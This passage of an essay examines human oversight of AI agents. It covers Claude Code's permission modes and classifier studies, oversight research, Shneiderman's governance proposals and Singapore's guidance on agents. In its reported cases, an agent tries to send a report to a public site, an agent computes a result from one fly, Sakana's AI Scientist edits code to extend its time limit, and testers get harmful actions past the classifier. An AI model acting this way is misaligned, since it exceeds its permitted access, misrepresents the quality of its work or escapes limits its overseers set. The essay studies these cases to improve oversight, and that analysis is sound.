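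√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points

A gap of 10 points is only about 1.5 times the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 applications from each group, the standard error falls to about 3.4 points and the gap becomes hard to dismiss. An analyst with the office's records could find such a gap in an afternoon. To prevent discrimination, the office should check its results regularly and correct the software, rather than expect clerks to spot the problem in individual files.

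### The right to be heard

A defender of these laws can reply that catching errors is only one purpose of human involvement. Article 22 also lets people contest a decision, which differs from having an employee review a recommendation on a screen. OQ believed that some of SCHUFA's data about her were wrong. A bank employee looking at her score could not have known this, however alert they were, but one who had to hear from her would have learned of her objection and had a reason to doubt the score.

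This reply is convincing, and neither Green's review nor the experiment refutes it. Participants in the experiment saw an AI recommendation but no objection from the applicant. A hearing can also matter to someone who turns out to be wrong, because they learn why they lost and can tell whether anyone considered their argument.

However, it supports a more limited conclusion than lawmakers sometimes draw. People can contest a decision only if they know about it, understand the reasons and have the time and confidence to object. If an office wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 5% of them complain, a perfect hearing corrects 50 mistakes. The other 950 depend on the accuracy of the software. Those least able to complain may be the ones who most need the benefit, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence that the system works.

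The other purpose is to give the applicant a person who is responsible for the decision, since a computer cannot answer for it. But the clerk who approves a recommendation may have had no say in buying the software, setting its threshold or deciding how many files to handle in an hour. If the clerk alone takes the blame, the people who made those choices have less reason to make them carefully. The AI Act handles this better than many of the policies Green surveyed, because it places its main duties on the provider and the deployer as organisations.

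Green would go further. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval. This would slow agencies down, and a small one might struggle to produce the evidence. An office could run a simpler test by planting known errors among its clerks' cases, as the company paying suppliers could. If the clerks corrected very few, the office would have to improve the software or the working conditions before relying on the clerks. It would still need someone to hear from the people it refused.

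## AI coding agents: which actions should wait for approval

A programmer working with an AI coding agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of different actions in a day, whereas a loan officer reviews one kind of decision. In Claude Code, a well-documented example made by the AI company Anthropic, the user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer. Most commands, such as running a test, are harmless, but some could delete a database or publish a password. Anthropic has measured how often people stop a dangerous command, so the approval calculation can use a measured detection rate instead of a guess.

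### Permission modes

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it wrote to any file or ran any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as safe, but users couldn't start a large task and walk away. The prompts also caused approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Some users switched the prompts off.

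Users can now choose among six modes. The table simplifies the list in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading the project's files and a few other actions | Sensitive work or unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Also editing files, and common commands such as moving or copying them | Code the user is reviewing |
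| Plan | Reading, plus commands that an automated check approves | Exploring a project before changing it |
| Auto | Everything, subject to automated checks | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Reading, plus tools the user has approved in advance; the system refuses almost everything else | Locked-down scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Isolated machines |

In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. At Anthropic, for example, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do. More often, Claude finds a safer way to continue by itself after a block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session,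 and Claude cannot make progress, the approval prompts return.

Current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. The user has therefore moved from in the loop to on the loop, or out of the loop if they leave the agent running overnight.

Some actions still need a person's approval in auto mode. Users and their employers can mark particular tools so that Claude always has to ask before using them. Commands that would delete critical folders also require approval, although users can turn off that prompt in bypass mode. Other controls are interlocks that block an action. Users can forbid an action in every mode. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, though a user can get around this block by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

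### A dangerous command among the safe ones

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts. This alone does not show that they are careless, since a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. To find out whether users are careless, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them in a coding study, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If a tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

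Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also counted the commands that either the tester or the classifier stopped, but not both, so we can calculate how many both stopped and how many neither did.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
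| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The column for commands that the classifier allowed is the most useful for deciding whether to keep a person as a second check. People caught only 6 of those 116 commands, about 5%, so using both checks would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. With so few catches, the true rate at which people catch these commands could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but even at 11% they would still miss most of the classifier's mistakes.

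Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason, but people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50, so part of the decline could reflect who was still answering. The classifier's detection rate did not change with the length of the session.

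Anthropic then examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

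### How much can a company's own test show?

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. But planting a known error is a good way to measure a detection rate, and the sample is large enough that the margin of error on the 13.6% figure is only about two percentage points either way.

The artificial setting is a bigger problem, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Programmers protecting their own code might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made the commands easier to catch. Even if such programmers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, about 41%, the classifier's rate would still be more than twice as high.

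A detection rate also means little without a false alarm rate, because a system that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic's post does not include the number of safe commands that the testers or the classifier wrongly blocked in the study. Backslash Security, which sells security products, cites earlier Anthropic figures showing that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of legitimate actions and missed 17% of real cases in which an agent did more than the user wanted. That is a detection rate of 83%, close to the 89% in the study.

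The comparison of real sessions fits the controlled study but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to reach a severity of 7. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the gap could be misleading if the safety systems flagged sessions differently in the two modes.

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. In one, a company hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But outside testers have got harmful actions past the classifier. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

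### Which actions still merit a person?

The approval calculation compares the loss a review prevents, q·d·L, with its cost, c + (1 − q)·f·B. Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful (q) and causes an average loss of £1,000 (L). A person takes 15 seconds to review each command, at a cost of 25p (c). They wrongly block 1% of good commands (f), and each wrong block costs £5 (B). The classifier costs almost nothing to run and wrongly blocks 0.4% of good commands. The detection rates (d) come from Anthropic's study.

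| Who reviews the command | Loss prevented | Cost of review | Result per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, at the average rate of 13.6% | £0.14 | £0.30 | Loses £0.16 |
| Person after 50 prompts, at 5% | £0.05 | £0.30 | Loses £0.25 |
| Classifier, at 89% | £0.89 | £0.02 | Saves £0.87 |
| Person reviewing what the classifier allowed | £0.01 | £0.30 | Loses £0.29 |

With these numbers, human review without the classifier is worth the cost only if the average harmful command would cause more than about £2,200 in losses. If a person reviews the commands the classifier has allowed, the threshold rises to about £53,000. Few edits to a programmer's own files could do that much damage, but a change to a live system might.

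A routine prompt is still a poor safeguard for a live system, because the person would probably miss about 95% of the classifier's mistakes. If one change in 200 to a customer database is harmful and would cost £100,000, the expected loss is £500 per change, which the classifier reduces to £55. Someone who clicks through quickly and catches 5% of the remaining mistakes reduces the expected loss by less than £3. A colleague who spends ten minutes on the change, at a cost of £10, and catches half of them reduces it by £27.50. The figure of one half is a guess, which a company could test by planting errors.

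Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes some Anthropic customers who do this. An engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when working on live systems and checks each action by hand. Engineers at two other companies keep control of communication with colleagues, such as emails or comments on their code. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so they are not a representative sample, but their exceptions are sensible. The table gives suggestions for handling some common actions.

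| Action | Suggested check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project's files or run its tests | None | Little can go wrong if nothing leaves the computer |
| Edit files that have a saved earlier version | Review the finished changes | The user can restore the old files |
| Run an unfamiliar command | Classifier | People seldom notice the dangerous ones |
| Change a live system or delete its data | Classifier, then an unhurried review | The loss may be large and permanent |
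| Send a message in the user's name | The user | Only the user knows what they want to say |
| Send passwords outside the company | Block it | Ordinary work should not require it |

### Can designers make people better overseers?

Anthropic responded to poor human review by replacing most of it. Mitchell and colleagues instead want companies to support reviewers, whose loss of skill and attention they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Reviewing is particularly hard for the user of a coding agent, who has to judge whether each step is safe while trying to finish their own task, and every refusal delays them.

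Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce confident, simplified plans that discourage scrutiny. This is plausible, but the paper does not show that it has happened in a particular product.

Their remedies include:

- asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
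- grouping related actions so that a person can review them together
- planting known errors, and giving reviewers a break or more training if they miss them
- scheduling breaks, and having people regularly do the work without AI
- separating the reviewer from whoever benefits if the agent's work goes ahead.

An important advantage of breaks, planted errors and separate reviewers is that they do not depend on a tired person noticing their own tiredness. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance.

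Some evidence counts against asking people to commit to a view before seeing the AI's answer. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI system, whose accuracy the researchers gradually reduced from 90% to zero. Physicians who formed their own view first did no better overall, and in the last stage they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial was a laboratory test of one skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training, so the approach might work elsewhere, but a company should test it before relying on it.

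Mitchell and colleagues doubt the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the person also has to follow. People in the tester study got worse with practice, which supports this doubt, at least within a single session. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but argue that no interface can make up for long hours or a reviewer's lack of expertise.

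Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks before human review, so the classifier partly fits their advice. But they would limit those checks to matters that need no judgement, and Anthropic also uses its classifier to judge whether an action matches what the user wanted. On the evidence so far, Anthropic is right to automate the routine approval of commands. Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger case on the work that remains for people, such as reviewing a change to a live database, where skill and time matter more.

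### Harmless commands, wrong results

An agent can also do bad work without running any dangerous commands. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing how well agents, including Claude Code, performed ordinary research tasks.

One task used videos of fruit flies near a light that switched on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across all the flies. Its answer fell within the accepted margin, but when the scientists examined its steps, they found that it had used only one fly, which happened to move at close to the group's average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with different flies.

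Another task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground or moving through the air. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible. An approval prompt would not help, because reading a file and drawing a graph are safe actions.

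The lead researcher had a test for larger errors that takes seconds. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so the lines for the two legs on a graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Only someone who knows how flies walk would think of this test.

A complete record would be much harder to use. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. Reading them all could take a person as much work as answering the question without help.

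Passi and Singh conclude that an overseer needs to understand what the agent can do, see what it is doing, control how it works, and intervene in time. They think companies concentrate on intervention because an approval prompt or a pause button is easier to build than a useful account of the agent's work. They recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also want employers to give overseers enough time and the authority to stop an agent or make it repeat the work. Otherwise, the user takes the blame for failures they had little chance to prevent.

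Their fieldwork shows how errors can go unnoticed, but not how often they do. The scientists were also looking for errors as part of their research, so an ordinary user might have accepted the fly result.

### Who made the judgement?

Some choices have no right answer, so checking for errors does not settle them. Anthropic studied such choices in a randomised trial, described in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to assess an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four decisions about the analysis and then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. Turner (2026) lists the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*. For example, the analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, and could study all member farms or only those that had enrolled.

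In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that analysts chose the option an AI agent favoured 86% of the time on four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Each decision had two defensible options. A coin flip determined which one the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge, and the agent argued honestly for it.

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the coin flips for the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent therefore seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through earlier technical choices. Someone who reviewed only the recommendation would have seen the result of those choices without knowing that a coin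 had decided which way the agent leaned.

When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Asking people how much they relied on AI is therefore a poor way to measure its influence.

Either option was reasonable, so the trial does not show that the analysts chose badly. It used one fictional task, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. A ban on agents would probably have led to worse analyses. The risk is that thousands of analysts who use the same agent could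 reach the same conclusion because of its bias, and then mistake their agreement for independent evidence.

Expertise may help more with errors than with judgement calls. Experience and education did not reliably protect the analysts from the agent's influence. But in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used an agent for a data-science test, and experts more often divided up the task and examined the agent's output. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. An expert can recognise an invalid method but has no error to object to when the agent chooses one defensible method over another.

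### Shneiderman and Shah on agents as tools

Shneiderman objects to the word "agent" because he thinks it makes a computer sound human and encourages misconceptions about what it does. In a March message to his mailing list, *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2026), he writes that people have goals and intentions, while any computer is "just a tool (or a supertool)".

Shneiderman proposes that people start with a request in ordinary language and then refine it with a control panel of buttons, menus and sliders. Software could choose the default settings and recommend changes. The panel would show users options they might not think of. ChatGPT, for example, has 25 built-in styles, but he says most users don't know about them, so they never ask for one. He expects visible choices to make it clearer that the user is responsible for the result.

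Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, agreed with much of this and liked the word "supertool", but objected that "just a tool" may understate the practical effects. He thinks AI systems, unlike hammers, change what users believe they know, reduce their motivation to learn, and make it unclear who deserves credit for the work. He attributes these effects to companies deploying the systems as if they had agency.

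Anthropic's trial supports Shah's point. The analysts had a tool in Shneiderman's sense and could have rejected every suggestion, but most adopted the agent's preferences and described them as their own. The trial does not refute Shneiderman, because the agent argued for one option at a time. A panel that showed both ways of measuring yield, with neither selected, would at least have shown the analysts that they had a choice. But if software set the default, users might accept it as readily as the analysts accepted the agent's advice.

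Shneiderman's examples are mostly searches, bookings and chatbots, where the user makes a few choices and can easily change them. A coding agent may make hundreds of choices while the user is away. Its control panel would be more useful if it showed what the agent can reach, such as which folders it can change, which websites it can contact and whether it has the password to a live database. Users could then see what damage the agent could do before they started the task.

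### Approving the plan instead of the steps

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. They evidently think more about plans, which makes sense because a plan describes what they will get, while a command may mean little to them. Separate research by Anthropic found that Claude Code users mostly decide what to build and let the agent decide how.

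However, the high rejection rate does not mean that users are good at spotting dangerous plans. Many probably rejected a plan because they wanted a different feature, not because they had noticed a danger. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in prompts but did not do the same with plans, so its study does not show how many dangerous plans people would catch.

Also, an approved plan controls the work only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. But an agent may change its plan when it meets an error, and the farming trial shows that the details of how a task is done can involve important judgements that are easy to miss. A plan should therefore list the choices that could change the result, with the main alternatives, and the agent should ask for approval again before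 departing from those choices.

Limits, by contrast, do not require anyone to pay attention while the agent runs. An agent with a read-only copy of a customer database cannot delete the original. Willison prefers this approach and wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Limits only work if the agent cannot change them. Passi and Singh describe an earlier research agent, Sakana AI's AI Scientist, which ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend it.

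Together, plans and limits probably give a user more control than approving every step. Answering 200 prompts at 15 seconds each would take 50 minutes, and people would miss most of the dangerous commands. The user could instead spend 10 minutes on the plan, 5 on the limits and 35 on reading the finished changes, which would also give them some chance of finding errors like the one with the flies. They would still approve a few individual steps, such as a change to a live system, where a mistake could get past the limits and nobody could undo it.

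Limits on a coding agent are useful only if programmers keep them in place. Anthropic says its sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, is safe but laborious to maintain because users have to configure each new capability. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Auto mode now ignores such broad rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. A company that wants its programmers to accept limits should therefore make it quick to grant an agent one extra permission for one task, so that nobody has to remove all the limits to get past one obstacle.

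## Who is told to decide: Shneiderman's fifteen recommendations and Singapore's guidance on agents

Someone has to set the limits on an AI agent and decide who may lift them. A programmer working alone can do both, but in a shop, bank or hospital these decisions may involve managers, software suppliers, auditors and regulators. Shneiderman's 2020 list of recommendations includes tasks for all of these groups. Singapore's 2026 guidance covers only AI agents but is more specific about which actions need a person's approval.

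### Fifteen recommendations at three levels

*Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists five recommendations for the team that builds a system, five for the organisation around it, and five for outsiders who oversee the industry. It does not tie each recommendation to a decision about human control, so the last column of the table is partly interpretation.

| Level | Recommendation | Who acts, and what they produce | How it could affect human control |
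|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Audit trails | Engineers build a record of what the system did | Shows when someone should have stepped in |
| Team | Software workflows | Engineers ask users what they need and check the data | Identifies decisions that users want to keep |
| Team | Verification and validation | Testers run the system on benchmark tasks | Shows which actions it can take alone |
| Team | Bias testing | Testers compare results between groups | Finds patterns that an overseer would miss |
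| Team | Explainable interfaces | Designers build displays that users can explore | Helps users challenge a result |
| Organisation | Leadership commitment | Senior managers set safety goals and pay for them | Gives overseers time and support |
| Organisation | Hiring and training | Managers recruit safety specialists and run exercises | Gives overseers the skill to step in |
| Organisation | Reports of failures and near misses | Staff describe what went wrong or nearly did | Shows where control is too weak |
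| Organisation | Internal review boards | Managers and staff meet to recommend changes | Can lead to a new rule on approvals |
| Organisation | Industry standards | Managers help write standards and adopt them | Sets a minimum for every company |
| Industry | Government regulation | Lawmakers and agencies write rules | Can require a person to decide |
| Industry | External audits | Accounting firms report on AI projects | Checks that promised controls exist |
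| Industry | Insurance | Insurers set conditions and pay for failures | Makes weak control more expensive |
| Industry | Civil society | Campaigners investigate and publicise harm | Puts pressure on companies for the people affected |
| Industry | Professional and research bodies | Members develop standards and test ideas | Supplies evidence on which controls work |

None of these recommendations specifies who should approve a particular action. They concern the people who design the controls, check whether they work and press a company to improve them. Shneiderman has also presented the list with government as a separate, fourth level. That version is clearer, because a government can compel a company to change its controls, which a professional body usually can't do.

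### Records, near misses and review boards

Shneiderman wants AI systems to carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The engineers who build the recorder choose what it records, and so decide which questions anyone can answer after a failure. In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues suggested that a medical device should record the time of every keypress and its sensor readings. Such a record might have helped explain the fatal overdose from the pain-relief pump, but only if investigators had obtained it. A hospital therefore also needs someone whose job is to secure the device after an accident.

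Falco and colleagues add that investigators need more than a recorder to explain an accident. Investigators also have to interview witnesses, examine physical evidence and work out what to change. Aviation has agencies that do this, but the researchers found that AI had neither a standard recorder nor a standard process for investigating accidents.

A near miss is a dangerous event that happens to end without harm. Shneiderman's models for reporting near misses include NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Lion Air flight from Bali was a near miss, and a fuller report from its captain might have kept the aircraft on the ground the next morning. With a coding agent, a near miss would be a user stopping a command that was about to delete a live database. The user may see no reason to report it, even though the next user may be less alert.

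Falco and colleagues want to require companies to publish anonymised incident data so that outsiders can study it. This would go further than aviation does, where airlines choose whether to disclose individual incidents and the public sees only an approved analysis of the combined data.

Internal review boards would use these records. Shneiderman models these boards on the hospital boards that meet every month to discuss failures and near misses. Of his fifteen recommendations, this one comes closest to a way of deciding where people keep control, because a board can see a pattern across many cases and recommend that a person approve that kind of action in future. But the board belongs to the company, and its managers can ignore the board's advice.

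Shneiderman notes that Google, Microsoft and Facebook have internal review processes for AI. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 technical contributors in finance, health, technology and other fields about their experience with internal AI governance. Such governance evidently exists outside the largest technology companies, though 17 interviews are too few to tell how common it is.

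### Auditors and insurers

The 2021 proposal covers systems that could cause serious harm, such as those in healthcare, transport and financial trading. A company would assess the risks before using such a system, keep an audit trail while it runs, and show that it follows the rules of each place and industry where it operates. Independent auditors would check all three, and the University of Maryland's *Making AI safe with independent audits* describes this as an annual process.

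Falco and colleagues model their proposal for AI audits on financial auditing. The United States introduced standard accounting principles in 1973, and the financial regulator required listed companies to adopt them within 18 months. The researchers argue that people now trust audited accounts except in cases of fraud, such as Enron. They propose turning laws and good practice on AI into audit rules that a company either meets or fails.

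Pass-or-fail rules suit some controls better than others. An auditor can easily check whether a benefits office keeps a log or has an override button, but whether its clerks have enough time to oversee the software is a matter of degree. An auditor could plant errors and require the clerks to catch at least half, but somebody has to choose that figure. The proposal leaves such choices to a process that seeks consensus among the people concerned, and to a national oversight board for each industry, which would also rule on compliance disputes. The researchers accept that so many boards would need a lot of resources, but expect them to be more agile than a single regulator.

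Insurers could use their prices to influence which controls companies adopt. The University of Maryland's example is a lower premium for self-driving cars with documented safety records. Suppose a warehouse robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of causing an injury that costs £1 million. The expected loss is £100 a day. A supervisor who prevented half of these injuries would save £50 a day, so an insurer could lower the premium by that much. It would then be worthwhile for the company to hire a supervisor at £40 a day.

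This addresses the problem that a company may leave other people's losses out of the approval calculation. But an insurer pays only for harm the company is responsible for by law or contract. In an interview for Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, Shneiderman said lawyers had told him existing liability law was probably good enough. That may be true of a robot that injures a worker, but it is less clear for an AI agent built from several companies' products. Methods for pricing agents' failures and attributing responsibility for them are still at an early stage.

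### A safety board for algorithms

In 2016, Shneiderman suggested a more powerful outside body, a National Algorithms Safety Board for the United States. According to Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*, the board would review how important programs work and disclose its findings. It would also investigate failures and inform the public, much as transport investigators do after a major crash.

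The board's influence would depend on its legal powers. In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Shneiderman (2017) lists its independence and its powers to demand evidence and enforce recommendations as matters to consider. His main model, the National Transportation Safety Board, can investigate a crash but can't order anyone to change a design. After the 737 MAX crashes, it made recommendations, but it was up to the aviation regulator to act on them. An algorithms board with the same powers could show that a company had relied too heavily on its overseers, but the company or a regulator would decide what to do.

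The board was still a proposal when Shneiderman returned to it in a 2023 essay. Maryland Today's *UMD Human-Computer Interaction Expert Says Faulty Machine Learning Algorithms Risk Safety* quotes him asking whether existing agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, could do the work instead. These agencies already know their industries and have legal powers. A separate board would be more useful when the same AI model fails in banks, hospitals and shops, since no existing agency would see all the cases. Congress does not appear to have created such a board.

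### Cost, short-term pressure and capture

Shneiderman records objections at each level. Critics call the team practices luxuries that most software teams must do without when technology changes so quickly. He replies that companies now release partially tested software, and that more careful work would make products more reliable and reduce the cost of injuries and damage. His argument is reasonable for a company that pays for its failures, but a small firm with a deadline may not expect to pay for them.

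Sceptics also doubt that organisations will stay committed to safety under pressure from schedules, budgets and competitors. Shneiderman suggests annual safety reports with standard measures and independent oversight, and admits that organisations may take years to commit seriously. His answer to short-term pressure therefore depends on outsiders who can check the reports.

Those outsiders may not be independent either. Industry experts often dominate professional organisations and may push for weaker standards. Shneiderman proposes more diverse membership and open reporting, such as the nonprofit Partnership on AI's public database of AI incidents. Open reporting is the stronger remedy, because it gives critics evidence even if the industry controls the organisation. Shneiderman also argues that regulation need not hold back innovation, citing rules on car safety and fuel efficiency that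 encouraged it.

Shneiderman thinks wide adoption of his fifteen recommendations "will take decades", according to the magazine Research Features. The magazine also reports that no industry is likely to carry out all of them and that researchers still need to test each one.

External auditing was still at an early stage in 2026. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that no standards yet exist for auditing the safety and security of AI. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the institute AVERI to promote independent audits of the most advanced AI models. AVERI helps to set standards but does not carry out audits itself. The Decoder reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million and that business customers and insurers could push AI companies towards audits if governments do not require them.

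The assessments that do take place vary widely. Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing* summarises a paper which found that most assessments rely on public information or on limited access that the developer controls, and that independent checks before release are uncommon. The paper cites the 737 MAX as a warning about letting companies certify themselves. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) criticises government projects for concentrating on how to evaluate the models, and calls for a permanent body to set audit standards.

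Companies have therefore made more progress with measures they run themselves, such as review boards, than with audits that would give outsiders power over them. Regulation is further ahead in some fields. For example, California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways within days because the company needed a permit.

### Singapore's principle: agents earn their autonomy

In May 2026 Singapore hosted an international meeting on AI safety, which led to a consensus report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks, the last of which is human oversight.

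Nobody can approve every action when an agent carries out a long chain of them, so under this principle people should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. They can approve actions beforehand, watch the agent as it works, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. A single product can combine several of these methods. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, made them watch while it used sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

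An agent starts with more approval requirements and loses some of them as it proves reliable. The consensus divides the work as follows:

- Agent developers build the screens that overseers use and the mechanism that makes the agent pause. They also use data on its performance to determine when it needs fewer approvals.
- Deployers choose the kinds of oversight and match them to the risks of their own work.
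- Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keeps oversight consistent when one agent passes work to another.

The AI Act also separates the duties of providers and deployers. The coordinator is a useful addition, because each agent in a chain may follow its own rules while nobody checks the combined result.

Proving reliability can take a long time. If an agent's true error rate is p, its chance of handling n cases without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an error rate of about 3/n, so after n faultless cases we can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that. An agent would need about 300 faultless cases to show an error rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to show one below 0.1%. The calculation assumes that somebody checked each of those cases properly and that new cases will resemble them. A developer who updates the underlying model may have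 to start counting again.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, describe a similar progression in four stages. People first make the decisions with an agent's advice, then plan and carry out work jointly with it. Later the agent performs limited tasks under review, and finally it works more freely within rules that people can audit. They illustrate this with an agent that answers customers' emails, but do not test the approach in a working business. Extending autonomy gradually is sensible, but evidence is still needed that companies can tell when an agent is ready.

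### Four tests for requiring approval

Singapore's government gives more detailed guidance in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's media and telecoms industries. A minister launched it in January, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The legal publisher Conventus Law places it among Singapore's non-binding guidance.

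IMDA suggests four kinds of action that should wait for a person's approval:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final medical or legal decision, or doing something that could create legal liability.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median one.
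- Actions that the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The test for unusual behaviour improves on rules based only on confidence and reversibility, because it could catch an agent that is confidently wrong. It works only if the software can recognise what is unusual. The test based on the user's wishes lets people with different attitudes to risk set different limits, but only in addition to the organisation's own.

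IMDA also suggests who should do what inside an organisation. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may see. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, while security teams set basic protections and look for weaknesses. Employees who use the agents attend training and report problems. If an approver can't be reached, the agent should not act, as at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

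The framework includes an example from Dayos, a company that sells business software and uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample of these every two weeks. It diagnoses another 30%, but an engineer must approve the solution. Dayos bars it from handling the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

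Asking whether review is realistic is a good addition, since many rules assume that it is. But Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible. If the agent reset a password for an impostor, an engineer could cancel the new password, but the impostor would still know whatever they had read. Two weeks would be a long time for such a mistake to go unnoticed.

IMDA recognises that approvers get tired and trust machines too much. It recommends tracking how quickly they respond and how often they reject or change an agent's proposals, and warns that a low rate of rejections or changes may mean they are approving without thinking. A low rate may also mean that the agent is good. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong, and an inattentive approver catches 15% of the mistakes. That approver makes three rejections. If another agent made only three mistakes in 1,000 actions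 and its approver caught them all, there would also be three rejections.

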